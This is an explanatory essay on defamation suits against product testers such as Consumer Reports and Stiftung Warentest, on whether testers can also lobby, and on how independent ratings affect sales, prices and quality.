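In 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed the Bose 901, an unusual loudspeaker that reflected most of its sound off the wall behind it. The magazine wrote that individual instruments seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and "tended to wander about the room". The publisher, known at the time as Consumers Union, refused to print a retraction, and Bose sued.

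Much of the case depended on the word "about". The engineer who wrote the article testified that the sound had moved along the wall between the two speakers. The trial judge found that this was not what "about the room" meant, so the sentence was false. The engineer insisted that he had used "about" to mean "along the wall". The judge did not believe that an intelligent man could have understood it that way, concluded that the engineer must have known the sentence was inaccurate, and awarded Bose roughly $115,000.

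A federal appeals court reversed the judgment, and in 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U. S., Inc.* by six votes to three. The justices accepted that the sentence was inaccurate, but held that Bose had not proved actual malice. The engineer's attempt in court to rationalise his choice of words did not establish that he had noticed the mistake when he published it.

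The more important part of the ruling concerned appeals. Appeal judges normally defer to the trial judge on whether a witness is believable, because the trial judge watched the witness testify. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.*, the Supreme Court required appeal judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice. This "independent review" protects a tester from a single hostile judge or jury. But lawsuits can still be long. The Supreme Court ruled 14 years after Consumers Union published its review.

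### Suzuki and the changed driving course

In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it tended to roll over in tests that imitated a driver swerving around an obstacle. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the rating again in its 60th anniversary issue. Companies have a limited time to sue over an article, but repeating an old finding can start a new period.

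The trial judge dismissed the case before it reached a jury. In June 2002 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Tashima wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Ferguson dissented.

The majority relied on events at the test track, which the Reporters Committee summarises. Test drivers took the Samurai through the course repeatedly without tipping it. According to Suzuki, the magazine's editorial director then told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." An executive who was not a test driver took the wheel, and the car tipped. Consumers Union changed the course to reproduce what had happened on that run, and the Samurai tipped again. Employees cheered, and one said, "That looked pretty good." Tashima wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Consumers Union had sought "a predetermined result".

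There is also an innocent explanation. A tester that sees a car tip once should find out whether it will tip again, and changing the course to repeat the manoeuvre is a sensible way to do so. Ignoring the first tip because the professional drivers had avoided tipping the car would have been irresponsible. The cheering is ambiguous, since engineers may be pleased to reproduce a fault without having wanted the car to fail.

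But a tester that keeps trying until something goes wrong can make one product look worse than another that is equally safe. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of tipping on each run. If a tester drives one 50 times and the other five times, the chance of seeing at least one tip is 64% for the first and 10% for the second. To compare them fairly, the tester has to drive both models equally often on the changed course, with the same drivers and at the same speeds.

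Consumers Union's main defence, as the Reporters Committee explains, was that nobody could prove actual malice when the review fully disclosed the test method. Disclosure makes deception harder, because readers and manufacturers can see that the course changed and object. But it is not a complete defence, since a published description of the course may not reveal why the tester changed it or what its staff said beforehand.

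The full Ninth Circuit then considered whether to rehear the appeal. Thirteen of its 25 judges voted to let the decision stand, 11 signed a dissent by Judge Alex Kozinski, and one stepped aside, according to the Reporters Committee. The three original judges filed amended opinions the same day, 19 May 2003, in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003).

The judges had decided only that a jury could reasonably find that Consumers Union rigged the test. Consumers Union argued that appeal judges should apply the independent review from the Bose case before a trial as well as after one, and send a case to a jury only if they themselves found the evidence of malice convincing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Supreme Court denies review Suzuki v. Consumers Union*, 2003), so the disagreement remained open.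 This matters to a tester almost as much as the definition of malice, because independent review that comes only after a trial can spare it the damages but not the cost of the trial.

The two sides settled in July 2004, before any jury heard the case, and Suzuki could not file it again. In a joint statement, Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. In a notice published with its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, Consumers Union told readers it stood fully behind the test, had retracted nothing and had paid Suzuki nothing. It also withdrew an earlier suggestion that readers write to Suzuki and General Motors about the case, so it had evidently been using its subscribers to pressure Suzuki.

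Both sides claimed a limited victory. Richard Samp of the Washington Legal Foundation thought Suzuki had already got what it wanted from the appeal court. *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes his view that companies in libel cases often care more about a public statement that restores their reputation than about money. His group had supported Suzuki, but the settlement terms fit his explanation. A company with this aim may find a suit worthwhile even if it expects no damages.

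### Has Consumer Reports ever lost?

Bose won at trial against Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, but lost in two higher courts. Suzuki won the right to a jury trial and then settled. Consumer Reports' supporters sometimes say that it has never lost a lawsuit over a rating, but that depends on whether an overturned judgment or a settlement counts as a loss.

The Isuzu case is the hardest to reconcile with a perfect record. In 1996 Consumer Reports rated the Isuzu Trooper, another off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped in the magazine's tests. In April 2000 a federal jury in Los Angeles found that several of the magazine's statements about the Trooper were false, and that it had made one of them with reckless disregard for the truth. The jury awarded Isuzu no damages, so Consumers Union could call the verdict a victory, but Isuzu could still tell customers that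 a jury had found the magazine's report partly false.

Sharper Image, a retailer, lost much more clearly. It sued in 2003 after Consumer Reports found that its Ionic Breeze air purifier removed very little dust and smoke. Sharper Image argued that the test suited machines that clean a room quickly, while its own worked quietly around the clock. In 2004 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because the company had not shown that it was likely to prove any of the statements false. Sharper Image had to pay $525,000 towards Consumers Union's legal costs.

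The judge could end the case this early because California has a law against suits that companies use to silence critics. Under it, a company that sues over a statement on a public issue must show at the outset that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, it pays the critic's legal fees. Some other states give critics much less protection, so a tester's legal costs can depend on where a manufacturer sues.

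None of these four suits ended with Consumer Reports paying damages. But two companies won important rulings against it during the litigation, and a third persuaded a jury that it had published false statements, so it would be misleading to say that it never lost.

### How German courts judge a test

German courts look less at what the tester believed than at how it carried out the test. In a leaflet for industry, BDI traces this approach to a Federal Court of Justice ruling of 9 December 1975. A leading German maker of ski safety bindings had sued Stiftung Warentest over a comparative test in the November 1969 issue of its magazine, and the court sided with the foundation. The court allows testers wide discretion in choosing products, methods and how to present results, provided that they are neutral and competent and make an honest effort to be objective.

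Some practices that make a test more accurate also help the tester meet these legal conditions. Buying products anonymously and refusing advertising help it show that it is neutral. An expert board is evidence of competence, and letting manufacturers check the measured values shows an effort to be objective.

A Munich court applied the same standard in January 2023, when a manufacturer of bicycle carriers sued to stop a tester from publishing a failing grade (Gesetze Bayern, 2023). The standard requires only that the tester's procedure and conclusions be defensible, which the court's summary explains as open to discussion. The judges did not have to agree that the tester had chosen the best method. They dismissed the claim and ordered the manufacturer to pay the costs.

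This discretion would probably protect most choices that change a ranking, such as whether sound counts for 40% or 55% of a headphone's grade. The beekeepers who attacked the honey test would also struggle in court, because they objected to a criterion rather than a measurement. A manufacturer has a better chance if it can point to a factual statement that the tester cannot prove.

### Ritter Sport and the origin of a flavouring

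In late 2013 Stiftung Warentest gave a failing grade to a whole-nut chocolate from the German company Ritter Sport because of piperonal, a substance that tastes of vanilla. The packet listed only natural flavouring, but the foundation wrote that the piperonal was artificial, which would have made the label misleading.

The laboratory had found piperonal in the chocolate but could not tell from this how the piperonal had been made. The foundation inferred that it came from a chemical process, because it knew of no natural source that could supply enough. Ritter Sport's supplier vouched that the piperonal was natural. In January 2014 a Munich court barred the foundation from repeating the claim, and an appeal court upheld the ban that September.

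The foundation would have had a stronger case if it had written that the chocolate contained piperonal, that it knew of no natural source on an industrial scale and that the manufacturer had not explained where the substance came from. Readers could then have drawn their own conclusions. But these statements would hardly have justified a failing grade. A bad mark for labelling had decided the overall grade, so the whole verdict depended on one inference. A tester that uses a knockout rule should therefore have especially good evidence for the result that triggers it.

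Stiftung Warentest lost another case over a factual statement in December 2014. It had included a company in a list of allegedly dubious investments and wrongly said that public prosecutors were investigating the people responsible. According to LHR, the company's law firm, the Munich appeal court issued a temporary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months in prison for disobeying it. The court objected to the statement about the prosecutors and did not ban Stiftung Warentest from warning investors about the company.

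An injunction of this kind can stop a false statement while shops are still selling the product, which damages cannot do. Ritter Sport got its first order within about two months. American courts very rarely forbid a publication before a full trial, because they regard such orders as censorship. This prevents a company from silencing an accurate warning for months, but it also lets an inaccurate one circulate for just as long.

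### Pyrexx's claim for damages

For decades, companies that beat Stiftung Warentest in court won injunctions but no damages. Before the Pyrexx case, BDI wrote that no final judgment had ever ordered the foundation to pay any.

Pyrexx makes the smoke detector whose "poor" rating the foundation later withdrew. The company lost revenue and customers' confidence, and the newspaper taz (2026) reported that the rating had put it in financial difficulty. According to Euro Security, the appeal court reasoned that a negative rating based on a flawed procedure can unlawfully interfere with a company's business. The court therefore held the foundation liable in principle.

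The ruling does not set the amount Pyrexx will receive. A court still has to estimate how many detectors the company would have sold without the rating, and separate the sales lost because of the test from those lost because of competitors or prices. No payment or further appeal seems to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

The court also held that the foundation is liable only for its own misconduct, not for mistakes made by outside laboratories. Euro Security, which generally welcomes the ruling, argues that liability for the laboratories' mistakes could have paralysed independent testing, because testers could not have calculated the risk.

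This distinction can be hard to apply. If a German tester and its laboratory misunderstood each other about a crash speed, as happened with the car seats, a court would have to decide whether the tester had written unclear instructions or the laboratory had misread clear ones. A tester that specifies every condition in writing can defend itself better if the laboratory misreads them, but it also takes on more responsibility for unclear instructions because it has designed more of the test itself. A tester that wanted only to avoid liability might let the laboratory choose the conditions, which would make its tests worse.

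The Pyrexx case also gives testers a reason to hesitate before correcting a mistake. When Stiftung Warentest withdrew the rating, it acknowledged the flaw that Pyrexx needed to prove. American law gives testers less reason to hesitate, because an honest mistake is not actual malice, but a publisher that learns of the mistake and repeats the statement risks a finding of actual malice. German testers also have a reason to act quickly, because a company can lose more sales the longer a wrong rating stays in print.

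### What it costs to win

Lee Levine, a lawyer who has represented news organisations, told the Reporters Committee that the whole purpose of the actual malice rule is to let critics speak without fear of lengthy litigation. The rule only partly achieves this. Suzuki's suit lasted eight years and ended without a trial.

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Suppose a tester would have to spend $3 million to defend a rating through a trial, and has a 5% chance of losing $20 million. Its expected cost is $4 million, and three quarters of that is legal fees. Raising the standard of proof for the company further would save the tester at most $1 million. Ending the case early and making the company pay the tester's fees could save most of the $4 million.

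Even Sharper Image's suit, which never reached trial, led to a bill of at least $525,000. Consumer Reports spends an average of about $3,000 to test, rate and review a product, so the same money would cover 175 products. Consumer Reports could absorb that bill, but for Ethical Consumer it would equal roughly 15 years of surplus at last year's rate. A small publisher facing a large manufacturer may have to withdraw a correct rating because it can't afford to defend it.

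German courts generally order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, up to limits that depend mainly on the amount in dispute. This discourages weak claims and helps a tester that is confident of winning. But a tester that loses pays for both sides, and an injunction may also force it to remove an article or stop selling a printed issue.

Nobody can count the tests that publishers dropped for fear of a lawsuit. The published cases come from organisations large enough to fight, so the threat to smaller ones is probably greater than it looks from those cases.

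### Keeping records that a judge may read

A tester's records can help either side. In the Suzuki case, the company used recordings from the test track as evidence of cheering, but the recordings also showed that the car had tipped. A tester without recordings would have been less embarrassed but would have found it harder to prove its result. It is better to record everything and to write down the reason for any change to the method before trying it. If Consumers Union's staff had noted at the time why they wanted to reproduce the executive's run, and how many runs each vehicle would get on the new course, the editor's remark would have been weaker evidence for Suzuki.

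The wording of an article needs the same care as the measurements. The Bose case began with an article that described sound wandering about the room, when the engineer had heard it move along a wall. Before publication, an editor can check each factual sentence against the notes and ask the engineer whether it describes what happened or only what seems likely. This takes a few hours for a typical article, and it also removes errors that would mislead readers even if no manufacturer sued.

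## Can an organisation both test neutrally and lobby?

Careful wording protects a tester in court, but a tester that also campaigns has a reason to word its findings more strongly. It may want a regulator to act, and regulators respond more readily to alarming results.

### Three arrangements

Consumer Reports both tests products and campaigns. It employs scientists, journalists and lobbyists, and may publish a test and demand a new rule on the same day.

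Which? also does both, funding its campaigns from the trading income left after costs. Its *Impact report* estimates that the organisation's work in the year to June 2025 could be worth up to £550 million to consumers, and says that its campaigning achieves more than its advice. Outsiders can't easily check such an estimate.

Which? can also sue, and has launched a £3 billion claim against Apple, arguing that the company steered owners of its devices towards its own cloud storage and overcharged them. About 40 million customers could receive up to £70 each, too little for almost anyone to sue over alone. In 2025 Which? was preparing to ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, for permission to represent them all. Which? continues to grade Apple's phones, and although a harsh grade for an iPhone would not help a claim about the price of storage, readers may still wonder whether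 the testers can ignore the dispute.

Stiftung Warentest's statutes keep it out of politics. A separate body, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), does most of the lobbying. Its members include the consumer centres of the 16 German states. The federation also takes companies to court. It sued Volkswagen in 2018 on behalf of diesel owners, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay up to €830 million to settle. The federation can quote Stiftung Warentest's tests, but it doesn't choose the products or set the thresholds. However, it has no magazine income and depends largely on public money, so it needs the support of the government it lobbies.

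### Why Ralph Nader left the board

Consumers Union's leaders quarrelled in the 1970s over how to balance testing and campaigning. Ralph Nader, a lawyer famous for a book attacking carmakers over safety, sat on the board and wanted the organisation to put more effort into changing policy. Rhoda Karpatkin, who became executive director in 1974, saw testing and advocacy as linked but wanted testing to remain its core work. Nader left in 1975.

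Karpatkin had taken over an organisation in debt during a recession. Readers paid for test results, so moving money from the laboratories to lobbying would have endangered the income that paid for both. Nader also had a strong case, because a safety rule protects people who never read the magazine.

Karpatkin stayed until 2001. The budget grew tenfold to $157 million, while consumer prices rose three- to fourfold, and Consumers Union built new laboratories and a car test track. It also kept lobbying. In 2000 it told Congress that the government should test all cars for rollover, and the federal road safety agency later added such a test. At the time, Suzuki was suing Consumers Union over the organisation's own rollover test, so Consumers Union had both a public and a private interest in official support for such tests.

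### Gas stoves and a climate foundation

In October 2022 Consumer Reports published an article on pollution from gas stoves. An editor's note disclosed that the Climate Imperative Foundation, which supports climate policy, had partly funded it, but did not give the amount. Cruz and Comer (2023), two Republican members of Congress, found a payment of $375,000 in the foundation's 2021 tax form. The Washington Examiner's *Ted Cruz turns up the heat on anti-gas stoves research groups* reports that the foundation had earmarked the money for "gas stoves and indoor air quality". In 2019 the foundation's executive director had argued for getting rid of gas stoves because of the climate rather than indoor air quality, writing "Your gas stove has to go" (quoted in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee).

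The first version of the study covered only two stoves, according to Money Talks News' *Report Highlights the Hidden Health Dangers of Gas Ranges*. Consumer Reports later extended it to five stoves and a cooktop, and ran more than 50 tests in an insulated chamber with a range hood. With one burner on low and the hood running, pollution stayed below the levels Consumer Reports' experts considered safe. With the burner on high, all six appliances produced potentially harmful levels of nitrogen oxides even with ventilation. Consumer Reports still recommends dozens of gas models, but its article *Is Your Gas Range a Health Risk?* advises readers to use a hood and open windows, and to consider an electric or induction stove when they buy a new one.

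The choice of threshold probably made little difference. The United States has no limit for nitrogen dioxide in indoor air, so Consumer Reports used guidelines from the World Health Organization and Health Canada, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Are gas ranges really a serious health risk*. For one hour of exposure, the WHO guideline is about 106 parts per billion and Health Canada's is about 90, both close to the American outdoor standard of 100.

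Other researchers have confirmed the main measurement. Stanford's *Gas stoves emit unsafe levels of nitrogen dioxide* (2024) describes a study of real homes, where nitrogen dioxide levels often exceeded health limits for hours after cooking, even in bedrooms. The effect on health is less clear. Inside Climate News' *Gas Stoves Account For More Than Half of Some Americans’ Exposure* cites a 2024 study that found no significant link between cooking with gas and asthma, but did link it to a higher risk of pneumonia and chronic lung disease than cooking with electricity.

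The grant is therefore more likely to have influenced the choice of topic than the readings. It came to less than 0.2% of a year's revenue at Consumer Reports, too little to make the organisation dependent on the foundation. But it would cover the usual cost of work on about 125 products, which is a lot for a single subject. Whatever their motives, Cruz and Comer were right to ask whether the foundation or Consumer Reports had first proposed the work. They complained that Consumer Reports had not answered most of their questions.

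The article soon became part of a political dispute. Three weeks after it appeared, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission cited Consumer Reports in a memo proposing a ban on gas stoves. The commission's chairman later said he was not looking to ban them.

### Lead in protein powders

On 14 October 2025 Consumer Reports published tests of 23 protein powders and shakes, and petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to limit lead in them. Consumer Reports' *Heavy Metals in Protein Supplements* (2025) explains that staff bought two or three samples of each product, replaced the labels with codes and sent the samples to an independent laboratory. In 16 of the products, one serving contained more than 0.5 micrograms of lead, the organisation's daily "level of concern".

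The figure comes from California, where a law called Proposition 65 requires warnings about certain chemicals. vLex's *Mateel Envtl. Justice Found. v. Office of Envtl. Health Hazard Assessment* shows how the state derived it. American workplace rules allow 50 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, and a worker breathes about 10 cubic metres in an eight-hour shift. The state divided the resulting 500 micrograms by 1,000 as a safety margin. An environmental group challenged the result as not protective enough, but an appeal court upheld it in 2018, according to Justia's *Mateel Environmental Justice Foundation v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*.

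Other official benchmarks are much higher. OEHHA's *Lead and Lead Compounds*, a page from the Californian agency that sets these levels, also gives one for cancer. Genetic Literacy Project's *Consumer Reports is fearmongering (again)* (2025) prefers a European benchmark for kidney damage. Applied to a single serving, the benchmarks give very different results:

| Benchmark for lead | Micrograms per day | Products above it |
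|---|---|---|
| California, harm to reproduction | 0.5 | 16 of 23 |
| FDA, children | 2.2 | 4 of 23 |
| FDA, women of childbearing age | 8.8 | 0 of 23 |
| California, cancer | 15 | 0 of 23 |
| European benchmark for kidney damage, 70 kg adult | 44 | 0 of 23 |

The table makes the powders look too safe by the FDA's standards, because the agency's levels cover everything a person eats and drinks in a day. Consumer Reports told its critics in *Answering Your FAQs* that the average American adult already takes in up to 5.3 micrograms of lead a day from food. That leaves 3.5 micrograms before an adult reaches 8.8. Two products contained more than 3.5 micrograms per serving: Naked Nutrition's Mass Gainer (7.7) and Huel's Black Edition (6.3). By this measure, the headline would have been about two products instead of more than two-thirds of them, but the ranking from least to most lead would have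 been the same.

Trade groups objected to the threshold. The Council for Responsible Nutrition argued that it could "overstate risk and cause unnecessary alarm", according to NutraIngredients' *‘Alarmist, misleading and unscientific’* (2025). Some scientists agreed. Andrea Love, a biomedical scientist, called the investigation "fearmongering" in Fox News' *Protein shake safety debate erupts after probe reveals lead in popular products*. White (2025), a pharmacologist, described the threshold as aspirational in *New report finds high levels of lead in some protein powders*, but thought that a few of the products delivered a worrying dose whichever limit one used.

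Consumer Reports answered that no amount of lead is known to be safe and that it had chosen the most protective standard available. It also rejected the European Union's supplement limit of 3,000 parts per billion, which is over seven times the average EU limit for other foods. These are good reasons to prefer a powder with less lead, but they don't show that 0.6 micrograms of lead a day will harm anyone.

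The makers disputed the measurements too. Huel's own tests found 1.5 to 2.2 micrograms per serving, according to Nutritional Outlook, which is at most about a third of what Consumer Reports found but still above its threshold. Consumer Reports replied that batches may differ and that it had averaged results from several. It published only the averages, so readers can't see how much the batches varied.

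Naked Nutrition told Treisman that its product had more lead because the serving was larger (*A study found lead in popular protein powders*, 2025). Per gram, it contained only about a third as much lead as Huel's. Consumer Reports pointed to a powder with an even larger serving and no detectable lead, but that one was not vegan, and plant-based powders generally contained more lead. Consumer Reports was still right to report the amount per serving, because a customer who drinks the recommended serving of Naked Nutrition's powder swallows all 7.7 micrograms.

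The strongest objection is that Consumer Reports claimed more in its petition, *High lead levels in protein powders* (2025), than its test was designed to show. It told the FDA and potential signatories that more than two-thirds of the products contained "unsafe levels". In its description of the test method, however, Consumer Reports says that the results show which products have comparatively more lead, not the point at which lead causes measurable harm.

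Consumer Reports also published results that made the problem look smaller. It listed seven of the 23 products as better choices for daily use, and in January 2026 it reported that five more powders had lead levels low enough for daily or nearly daily use. Consumer Reports' *Protein Supplements Test Methodology and Test Results* (2026) shows that it used the same threshold in the second test. An organisation interested only in alarming people would have had little reason to publish that test.

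### Instacart's price experiments

In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, published an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Hundreds of volunteers had looked up the same items from the same shops at the same time. Instacart, which was using AI pricing software to run experiments, showed some volunteers prices up to 23% higher than others saw for the same item.

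A single shopper sees only one price, so could not have discovered this alone. Consumer Reports could not have solved the problem by recommending a better product. After the public reaction, Instacart ended the experiments. In 2026 Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and the city of Seattle passed laws that restrict how shops and delivery services use personal data and AI tools to set prices. The investigation helped to bring about these laws, but legislators were already considering the issue. A month before the investigation appeared, New York had begun requiring companies to disclose such pricing.

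Showing that two people were charged different prices does not require a safety threshold, but the reason for the difference was harder to establish. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and the investigation did not show otherwise. Legislators may have good reasons to restrict pricing based on personal data before it spreads, but the test results are not evidence that Instacart did this.

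### What each side gets right

Supporters of combining testing and lobbying can point out that a rating helps only people who read it and have a better product to choose. A subscriber can avoid a powder with a lot of lead, but a limit on lead would also protect people who have never heard of the test. Campaigners also need evidence, which a tester's laboratories and readers can supply. When Which? examined the privacy of 12 smart devices, including air fryers that asked for permission to record sound, Britain's data protection regulator agreed that many of them fell short of its expectations.

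The argument against doing both is that a campaign gives the tester a stake in the result. If the tester has asked for a limit on lead, a test that finds hardly any lead weakens its case. Staff may then, without noticing, pick the products most likely to fail or the strictest available threshold. Readers who oppose the campaign may also stop trusting the tests, even when the measurements are right, as probably happened with gas stoves.

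Grants tied to a topic add to this concern. The Hewlett Foundation gave Consumer Reports $500,000 in 2018 for work on clean transport and energy, partly to reduce global warming pollution. Packard Foundation's *Consumer Reports Inc* lists a $450,000 grant awarded in 2026 for a programme on AI. Grantable's *Consumer Reports Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $11.4 million in grants from 119 funders between 2022 and 2025. That is less than 2% of the organisation's revenue in those years, but even a small grant can determine which of two possible investigations goes ahead.

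A tester that never lobbies can still have some of the same incentives, because alarming results sell magazines. Stiftung Warentest also has to choose thresholds for pollutants. If another organisation runs the campaigns, testers no longer face pressure from colleagues with a petition to promote, but they still have an incentive to get headlines.

### Which safeguards help?

Disclosure is the main protection against donors who choose the topics. The gas stove article named its funder, but readers also needed to know the amount, the purpose and who had proposed the work. A tester can also accept grants for its campaigns but pay for its tests from general income. It could still choose topics to suit its campaigns, so it should also publish how it decides what to test.

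A tester can stop staff from choosing a convenient threshold by publishing it in advance, like the weights, and keeping it for later tests. It can also show how many products fail under other recognised limits. A five-line table would have shown readers how much the protein powder headline depended on California's figure.

Neither measure stops campaigners from exaggerating in a petition. To prevent that, the scientists who ran the test need the power to approve every factual claim the campaigners make from it. With that power, the scientists could have replaced "unsafe levels" with "more than our level of concern", and the request for a legal limit would still have made sense.

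## Do independent ratings change sales, prices and quality?

Ratings can affect what shops stock, what they charge and what manufacturers build, although one reason testers lobby is that a rating seems to help only the people who read it. These wider effects are hard to measure because good products tend to sell well anyway. If Consumer Reports praises a washing machine and sales rise, buyers may be following the magazine, or they may have heard from neighbours that the machine is quiet.

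To separate the two, a researcher needs a rating that changes while the product stays the same. This rarely happens on purpose, but a tester's mistake can have the same effect.

### Car seats in online auctions

In January 2007 Consumer Reports ranked infant car seats using crash tests that were far more violent than it had intended, and withdrew the ranking two weeks later. Uri Simonsohn, then a professor at the Wharton School, used the episode to study how buyers responded. For *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), he collected 5,471 online auctions of car seats that ended before the article, during the two weeks when people believed it, or after the retraction.

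The study followed six seats that Consumer Reports had ranked in both 2005 and 2007, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. Four had fallen in the new ranking and two had risen. For each place a seat gained or lost, its average auction price rose or fell by about three percentage points. The average move was four places, which changed the price by about 12%, so a seat that had sold for $80 would sell for about $70 after falling that far. After the retraction, prices almost immediately returned to their old level, with one exception.

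This is strong evidence that the ranking itself moved prices. Bidders could not have known which seats would do badly, because the faulty results had little to do with what people previously believed about the seats. The study is smaller than the number of auctions suggests, because they involved only six seats, and a shop's discount on one seat could have affected hundreds of auctions. But to explain the results, a coincidence of this kind would have had to start when the article was published, end when it was retracted and move the prices of several seats in the directions the ranking predicted.

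Simonsohn had not expected prices to recover so quickly. In laboratory experiments, people often keep using information after they learn it is false. Parents could wait, read other reviews and look up the correction, which participants in such experiments usually can't do. The correction was also unusually prominent. A database of local newspapers contained 51 articles about the original tests and 118 about the retraction. A tester that corrects a hand cream's grade can't expect this much coverage.

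The exception was an Evenflo seat, whose price did not recover. It had also failed a frontal test at 30 mph, and bidders evidently remembered that the speed error did not invalidate that result.

Auction prices also miss some of the harm that a wrong rating does, such as money that people spend because of the rating and can't get back when it is retracted. According to Just Auto's *US magazine junks child seat test*, some parents apparently replaced seats they had only just bought.

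Buyers may react less to a rating when it concerns money rather than a child's safety. Gillingham and Houde (2019) studied a correction to the official fuel-economy ratings of 1.6 million vehicles, which also changed the information but not the product. They estimated that buyers would pay only 15 to 38 cents less for a car for each extra dollar of expected future fuel costs. They see this as short-sightedness, though some buyers may also have missed the correction or never trusted the original figure.

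### Sales after a bad grade in Germany

The most detailed German evidence on sales comes from Olbrich, Jansen and Teller's *Quantifying Anti-Consumption of Private Labels and National Brands* (2016). In purchase records from about 30,000 households between 2006 and 2011, they found 30 products that Stiftung Warentest had graded 3.6 or worse, including coffees, shampoos, detergents, chocolates and pet foods. They compared the 34 weeks before each grade appeared with the 34 weeks after.

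| | National brands (21) | Shops' own brands (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Market share index, before | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Market share index, after | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Price relative to product group, before | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| Price relative to product group, after | 1.21 | 0.62 |

The index puts market shares on a scale from 0 to 1 within each product group, so that coffee and shampoo are comparable. It fell by 71% for national brands and by 42% for shops' own brands. These falls suggest large losses, but they are not percentages of sales. Olbrich and his co-authors think that people who buy a shop's own brand care mainly about its low price and so pay less attention to the grade.

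The bad grades probably did not cause the whole decline. The study has no comparison group of similar products with good grades, so it can't show how much share a typical shampoo would have lost over the same 16 months. Many groceries stay on sale for only a few years, and the researchers tracked each one by its barcode. If a manufacturer improved its recipe after the test and sold the new version under a new barcode, the old product's sales would collapse even if customers stayed loyal to the brand. Olbrich and colleagues say later studies should account for new product versions and shops' decisions to drop a product.

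The same article summarises a 1984 German survey by Wolfgang Fritz and others, in which up to 92% of shops and mail-order companies said they had stopped selling badly graded products. Of the retailers, 82% reported lower sales after a bad grade, and revenue fell by 15% to 27%. Only 19% of manufacturers reported a significant fall in revenue. A manufacturer can sell the product elsewhere and usually has other products, so a loss that is obvious in one shop may barely affect its total revenue. The survey is more than 40 years old and relies on companies' own reports, but 15% to 27% is probably a safer guide to the typical loss than the much larger fall in the index.

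### Prices after a test

The badly graded national brands in the table became about 7% more expensive relative to their competitors. Shops had begun including them in special offers less often, perhaps because they did not want to advertise a product that had just failed a test.

Rroshi and Weichselbaumer (2021), in *What is in a price?*, found a similar pattern in a much wider range of goods. They compared prices shortly before and after the publication of German test results, for product groups that make up about 5% of household spending in the consumer price index. This is better than comparing good products with bad ones, because a product's quality is unlikely to change in the week its grade appears. Prices of durable goods rose after good results and fell after bad ones, while prices of non-durable goods did the opposite.

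The result for durables is easy to explain, since more people want the test winner and its seller can charge more. The result for non-durables is harder. Losing products may become more expensive because they have fewer special offers. A winning shampoo may become cheaper because shops use it to attract customers, who will buy other things while they are there.

### Is the more expensive product better?

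Economists have long used test results to study whether more expensive products are better. Alfred Oxenfeldt published the first such study in 1950, and many others have followed. These studies usually report a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if price and quality rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the better products are always cheaper. Murphy's *Price and Quality Relationships in Local Service Industries* puts the usual result in American studies at 0.20 to 0.25. In 1977 Hermann Diller found an average of about 0.2 for more than 4,000 German products.

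A coefficient of 0.2 means that differences in quality account for only 4% of the variation in price (0.2 squared). If prices and scores follow bell curves, the more expensive of two products will be the better one about 56% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.25 this rises to 58%, which is still not much better than chance.

The correlation between price and quality varies widely by kind of product. *Price-Quality Correlations for Packaged Food Products* (1979) reports a correlation near zero for 679 brands of food over 15 years. *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) covers nearly 200 products that Consumer Reports had tested, and reports higher correlations for goods that can differ more in quality and lower ones for innovative products and convenience goods. In Germany, Rroshi and Weichselbaumer found that more expensive durables tended to be better and more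 expensive non-durables tended to be worse, even before the test results came out.

Murphy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that these studies depend on how well the scores measure what buyers value. Consumer Reports may weight a dishwasher's properties differently from how buyers would, and it does not score beauty, which many people willingly pay for. An expensive camera made for underwater photography may do badly in a general test. Each of these differences would weaken the correlation between price and score even if buyers knew exactly what they were getting.

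Murphy tried to avoid the problem by using customers' own ratings of 19 local services in Washington, D.C., such as plumbers and dry cleaners. Only three of the 19 showed a consistently positive link between price and quality, and in repair services the link was often negative. But this method has the opposite weakness, because customers who have just received a large bill may give a lower rating for the same work.

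A weak correlation between price and quality doesn't show that a market works badly or that ratings have failed to affect it. A good product that sells in large numbers can become cheap to make, which lowers the correlation and benefits everyone. If tests drive the worst products off the shelves, and these were also the cheapest, the correlation among the remaining products may fall although buyers are better off. The studies do show that price is a poor substitute for a test. In Stiftung Warentest's 2019 test, headphones costing €48 sounded better than the €170 winner.

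### Star ratings

Most shoppers now have another free guide to quality in other customers' average star ratings. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon's star ratings with Consumer Reports' scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and sunblock. The Fiscal Times puts the number of individual ratings at 344,157.

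*Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), a press release from the researchers' own university, reports that when one product had more stars than another, it also had the higher Consumer Reports score only 57% of the time. Stars are about as informative as price. Shoppers nevertheless relied heavily on the average rating, even when it came from very few ratings. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.2 stars, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.27 stars, so a lead of 4.4 over 4.2 means almost nothing.

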